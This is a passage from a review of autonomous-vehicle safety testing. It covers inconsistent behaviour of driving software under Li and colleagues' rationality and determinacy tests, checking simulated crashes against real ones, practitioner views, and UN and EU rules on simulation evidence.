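Five of the eight systems, including all four learned ones, sometimes passed a hard test but crashed in an easier version of it. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the situations where it occurred. Testers often assume that software is what Li and colleagues call *rational*, meaning that if it passes a hard test, it will also pass easier versions. Software can also react to details that should not matter. LMDrive, one of the learned systems, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first.

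Any search guided by danger can miss failures in software that behaves irrationally, because the solver concentrates on the most threatening states and may never try the milder ones in which the software crashes.

A second assumption is that if a run succeeds, a test started from any state along the way will succeed too. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second passes through 27.5 on its way to a stop, so it should stop just as well if a test begins at 27.5. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when it had already slowed from 30, and Autoware needed 22 metres more. Seven of the eight systems failed this kind of test for braking, and all eight failed it for acceleration. CARLA's autopilot crossed a junction safely in one run, but when the researchers restarted the run 2.7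 metres further on, with both cars at the positions and speeds they had reached, it accelerated more gently and crashed.

In methods that begin in the middle of a run, such as Foresee with its ten-second clips, a crash may occur only because the software has just started. Replaying a run from the beginning, as the tree search over seeds does, avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot provide strong enough guarantees unless developers design driving software to be rational and determinate. They put the required reliability at about one failure per 100 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, random tests would have to run for 300 million hours without a failure to show this. They doubt that anyone can guarantee rationality in a system that learns the whole driving task.

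The experiments are good evidence against generalizing from a few hard tests. They are weaker evidence against estimating failure rates, because a random sample of traffic gives a valid estimate even if the software is inconsistent, though such an estimate is expensive.

The proposed tests also leave out many situations. Li and colleagues restrict them to normal operating conditions, in which other drivers obey the rules and there are no temporary construction sites. Such tests would not have covered the construction closure on Route 101 that Waymo's cars entered. Real drivers also break rules in ways that a careful driver can survive. FREA and ScenePilot are designed to include such cases by checking whether the ego vehicle can still escape. Li and colleagues object that finding a safe response can be as hard as designing an autopilot, and the fact that both methods rely on rough estimates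 supports this objection. But ScenePilot's retrained driver avoided most of the crashes, so a search can produce useful scenarios without determining exactly whether escape is possible.

### From the simulator to the road

The most direct way to check a simulated failure is to recreate it with a real vehicle on a test track. A tester would also need to recreate some runs in which the simulated car did not crash. Otherwise, the tester could not tell whether the simulator had predicted anything or whether the car crashed easily in any difficult situation. If the real car crashed in 15 of 20 runs that ended in a crash in simulation, and in 2 of 20 that did not, the simulator would be informative but imperfect.

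The crosswalk, highway and truck searches did not include such a check. Feng and colleagues' track tests came closer because they used a real car, but they did not measure how well the car perceived other traffic.

Song and colleagues showed practitioners a study in which a printed patch on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt made the driving software behave unsafely. The practitioners said they had seen similar problems in practice, where the colour of someone's clothing caused a system to miss part or all of the person. They were more doubtful about a method that alters individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such an image. This informal evidence supports testing the effects of clothing in simulation, but it doesn't show how often a particular simulated failure would recur.

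Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, work in the opposite direction, from real crashes to simulated ones. They started with 2,295 crash reports from the American road-safety agency NHTSA and removed those with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because the simulator could easily reproduce these movements. Of the 235 crashes that remained, 214 happened at intersections.

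A language model wrote a scenario for each of 20 clusters of crash reports. It first rewrote the description, replacing details that the simulator could not reproduce or that were irrelevant to the software under test. It then adjusted the scenario after trial runs, for example to bring the vehicles closer together. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the ego vehicle. The method gives testers realistic starting points, including work zones that a standard braking test omits. But neither the software nor the exact events match the original crashes, so a crash in one of these scenarios does not confirm that the simulator is accurate.

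### What practitioners made of the research

Song and colleagues' review also shows which methods a car maker might use. They summarized 17 studies, chosen from 1,389 search results, and presented the summaries to the 21 practitioners. The findings are the first impressions of practitioners at one company, not results from trials of the methods.

The practitioners generally preferred methods that learn from recorded traffic or otherwise keep scenarios realistic. Of the four studies that used reinforcement learning, they considered one highly relevant because it coordinates several surrounding vehicles and then makes them brake or change lanes when a risky situation arises. They thought another, which trains a pedestrian to cause collisions, could add useful scenarios. They questioned the realism of the other two, which search for violations of several requirements at once.

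They rated an earlier version of Li and colleagues' approach highly. In their experience, differences between versions of the software show up most clearly near the limit of what a car can handle, for example where only emergency braking would prevent a crash.

The obstacles were often practical. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely change, and its systems do not yet support large numbers of arbitrary simulations. Some methods also chain several models and tools, which would take considerable work to integrate. The practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing methods, and they had not settled how much coverage is enough or how to measure it.

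### What regulators accept from simulation

In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They are not all in force. The draft Regulation on approving such vehicles counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), which gives them until late January 2027.

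The forum also considered a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposal, which requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, and monitor their vehicles after release. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, both drafts rely more on these elements and on the manufacturer's safety management than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

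The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), already in force, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and lets manufacturers submit simulation results. It includes criteria for judging those results and principles for assessing whether the simulation tools are credible. A manufacturer that reports crashes from a failure search would therefore also have to show why the authorities should trust the simulator.

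The EU has stricter requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for this use and added a list of test scenarios. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria. The car may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid colliding with anything that crosses or cuts in ahead of it.

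Taken literally, this includes collisions that Li and colleagues would call unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared needs 5.3 metres to stop, even with no response delay, so it would hit a pedestrian who stepped out two metres ahead. The manufacturer can lower the maximum speed for the car park, and a failure search could help find a speed at which the car stops in time.
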